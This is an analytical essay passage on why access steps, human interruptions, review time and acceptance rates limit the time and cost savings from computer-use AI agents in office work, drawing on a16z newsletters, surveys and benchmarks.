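Access matters most when a task has many access steps, because each one can fail. Suppose, as an illustration, that the agent that enters the payroll clerk's overtime has to pass ten access steps, such as opening a shared folder, signing in to the payroll site and getting a security code. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten work about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). At 99% per step, all ten work about 90% of the time.

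How much a failure matters depends on whether someone is there to fix it. If a task has ten steps that each fail 5% of the time, a run has half a failure on average, so a clerk who can fix each failure in five minutes loses two and a half minutes per run. If the agent works overnight with nobody there, it gets stuck on four nights out of ten, and the work is still unfinished in the morning.

Now suppose IT permanently settles seven of the steps by installing the software, sharing the folder and approving the connections. The job then depends on the other three steps all working in the same run, which happens about 86% of the time. If a renewable access token also replaces the sign-in and the security code, only one uncertain step is left, and the overnight job succeeds 95% of the time.

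Real failures often share a cause. If the agent's work account expires, for example, several steps fail together. For the same failure rate per step, more runs would then finish without a failure than calculated.

### When an agent saves time

Access problems also take up the time of the employee who has to step in. Suppose a task would take an employee 96 minutes, about the median in OSWorld 2.0. If an agent does the task but needs help four times, for five minutes each, and the employee spends 15 minutes reviewing the result, the employee spends 35 minutes in total and saves 61.

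The employee saves those 61 minutes only if the work is acceptable. If the employee has to start again, the task takes the original 96 minutes plus the 35 already spent on using the agent. The average saving in minutes is therefore 96 times the acceptance rate, minus 35. If the employer has already set up the access and the agent needs no help, the only time to subtract is the 15-minute review.

| Share of work accepted | Average saving with four interruptions | Average saving with access already set up |
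|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 minutes lost | 4 minutes |
| 42% | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 70% | 32 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 95% | 56 minutes | 76 minutes |

The agent starts to save time when the employee accepts about 36% of its work if there are four interruptions per task, or about 16% if there are none. Removing all four saves 20 minutes per task, as much as raising the acceptance rate by 21 percentage points. At an acceptance rate of 42%, which is close to the best published completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, better access that removed the interruptions would multiply the average saving by five. The employee would save more time, however, with an agent that had a 70% acceptance rate and still caused all four interruptions.

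Setting up the access also takes time. If IT spends two hours on it, the company recovers that time after six tasks. That takes just over a week if an employee does the task every day, but the setup isn't worth it for a task that comes up once a year.

These assumptions overstate the loss from rejected work, because an employee can often repair it instead of starting again. But they are generous in assuming that a 15-minute review finds every serious mistake. If the clerk misses an error and the company pays the wrong salaries, fixing the problem could take far more time than the agent saved.

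### What companies with working agents report

*Can Agents Use a Computer Yet?*, an August 2026 newsletter from the investment firm a16z, gives the most detailed account of real deployments. It is based on conversations with companies that use or sell computer-use agents. It doesn't name the companies, and a16z invests in the field.

One of the companies makes roughly 15 to 20 million automated visits to web portals a month to collect retail data. Ordinary scripts do most of this work. When a retailer changes its portal and breaks a script, an agent finds the fault and repairs it. The company says it has halved the team of engineers that maintained the scripts and moved staff to other work.

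Another company, which manages computer systems for clients, uses agents in 27 workflows to process about 1,500 to 2,100 IT tickets a day. It hopes to move 20% to 25% of the staff on its less profitable contracts to other work.

These companies do the kind of work in which access is easiest to reuse. In a common arrangement, the agent goes through a workflow once, the system saves the steps as ordinary code, and it calls the model again only when something breaks. This setup works much like the older office automation described earlier, except that the agent can do the repairs.

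According to the newsletter, the model is no longer the main bottleneck for such work. Buyers care more about permissions, knowledge of the company's procedures, security reviews and what happens when something goes wrong. The manager of one operation that runs millions of automated tasks a month didn't know which model the supplier used.

However, models had to become capable enough first. One founder told a16z that they weren't good enough to run in production on their own until Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If that is typical, access became the more important limit for narrow, repetitive work only this year. The newsletter also describes a clear selection effect, since a16z found no sophisticated uses among the users it spoke to, and companies whose agents failed at harder jobs had less to show an investor.

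Some of the remaining failures are hard to classify. For example, an agent submits an insurance claim and the portal confirms receipt. Two days later, the insurer phones the office to check the policy number. An employee could answer in thirty seconds, but the agent never learns about the call, and the claim stalls. This is an access gap, the difference between what the employee and the agent can reach, although it doesn't involve passwords. A better model wouldn't help unless someone connected the agent to the phone or told it to follow up.

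Other failures come from the agent's lack of ability. For example, an agent might misread "net 60" in a contract as "net 30" and enter the wrong payment deadline in the accounts. The deadline is believable, so nobody notices the mistake until an invoice goes out.

A company can save labour even if a person reviews every output, provided the review takes much less time than the task. For the 96-minute task above, a 15-minute review still leaves a large saving. The newsletter's claim that reviewing every output leaves no saving is therefore too strong, though it is closer to the truth for short tasks. If an employee can update a customer record in two minutes and needs nearly as long to check the agent's version, the agent saves little time.

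The hourly cost figures also need correcting, because the agent is slower than a person. The newsletter puts an agent working through the screen at roughly $6 to $8 an hour, compared with about $10 for outsourced staff abroad and $30 to $45 for office staff in the United States. But the agent may need eight to ten minutes for a task that takes a person two to three, according to the same newsletter. At the midpoints, the task costs about $1.05 with the agent, 42 cents with staff abroad and $1.56 with American staff. The agent is therefore about a third cheaper than the American employee, whereas the hourly rates suggest a saving of 70% to 80%. Reusing saved code would cut the agent's cost considerably.

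### What surveys say about stalled projects

Surveys show that many agent projects stall, but they give less information about why. *85% of Enterprises Are Testing AI Agents. Only 5% Are Running Them* (Ellison, 2026) reports figures from Cisco, which sells networking and security products. Ellison names reliability as the main constraint, citing a director at Amazon and researchers at Princeton.

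The two percentages don't establish that. A company might keep an agent in testing because it makes mistakes, because the security team hasn't approved its access, or because the test began last month. Cisco also benefits if companies conclude that agents need more supervision and security.

Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to technology buyers, predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the big improvements in agents' ability to use computers, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

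In a more useful survey, companies would record why each attempt stopped, with separate counts for refused sign-ins, missing permissions, wrong results and work that nobody had time to check. They would also count the jobs they never gave to an agent because the access looked too hard to arrange. Failure rates leave out those jobs, which may be where limited access holds back automation most.

### From tasks to jobs

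An agent can take over many of an employee's tasks without taking over the job. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that ends when the agent delivers a result, such as preparing one expense claim, from responsibilities that continue. Someone who looks after a department's expenses also has to notice missing receipts, answer the auditor's questions and revise claims when a policy changes. An agent would need access to the mailbox and the records for as long as it held that responsibility, including weeks when it had nothing to do.

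Tests also leave out a large part of what employees do. According to *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a set of agent benchmarks together covered 56.5% of work activities, and the broadest of them, GDPval, covered 47.8%. Employers can't judge from those scores how well agents would do the rest.

Companies also use the same program in different ways. a16z's *The Rise of Computer Use and Agentic Coworkers* gives the example of SAP, whose screens each customer adapts to its own needs. An agent that has learned one company's version may need new instructions for the next, as a new employee would. Staff may know some of these instructions but never have written them down.

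Suppose an agent can help with 24 hours of a clerk's 40-hour week and saves the same proportion of time as in the example above, 61 minutes out of 96. If all its work is acceptable, the clerk saves about 15 hours a week but still has 25 hours of work, so the job doesn't disappear. A department with five such clerks saves about 76 hours, almost two full-time jobs, provided that it can divide the remaining work among three people. This is closer to the plan of the company with the IT tickets than to Aschenbrenner's picture of an agent filling a vacant job.

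Saving an employee's time doesn't always get the work finished sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a workflow that were not causing the delay. If a manager takes three days to approve an expense claim, an agent that prepares it an hour faster hardly changes when the employee gets the money. The company saves an hour of labour, but it would have to change its approval rules to pay the claim days sooner.

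### Firms built around agents

A new company can avoid many of these problems because it has no old claims program and no shared folders with fifteen years of confused permissions. It can choose a payroll provider that accepts agents, write its procedures down from the first day and give every agent its own identity with narrow rights. Similarly, during electrification, a new factory could start with the production-line layout that an old one had to be rebuilt to get.

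If such firms can offer the same service for less, they could take customers from older ones. Office work might then become automated faster than existing companies change their habits, a possibility that forecasts based on slow reorganisation can easily leave out. There is little evidence yet that this is happening. The companies a16z describes all added agents to work they were already doing.

A new firm also can't redesign other organisations' systems. It still needs a bank, a tax office's website and its customers' ordering portals. If it controlled seven of the ten access steps in the example and outsiders controlled the other three, one unattended run in seven would still get stuck.

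The need for someone to take responsibility for the work can also limit automation. Suppose a new bookkeeping firm promises that a qualified accountant will check everything its agents do. In a 35-hour week, an accountant can do about 22 of the 96-minute tasks alone, or review 140 at 15 minutes each. Even with perfect access and no rejected work, the firm could handle only about six times as many tasks per accountant. To handle more, it would have to shorten the reviews or review only some of the tasks.
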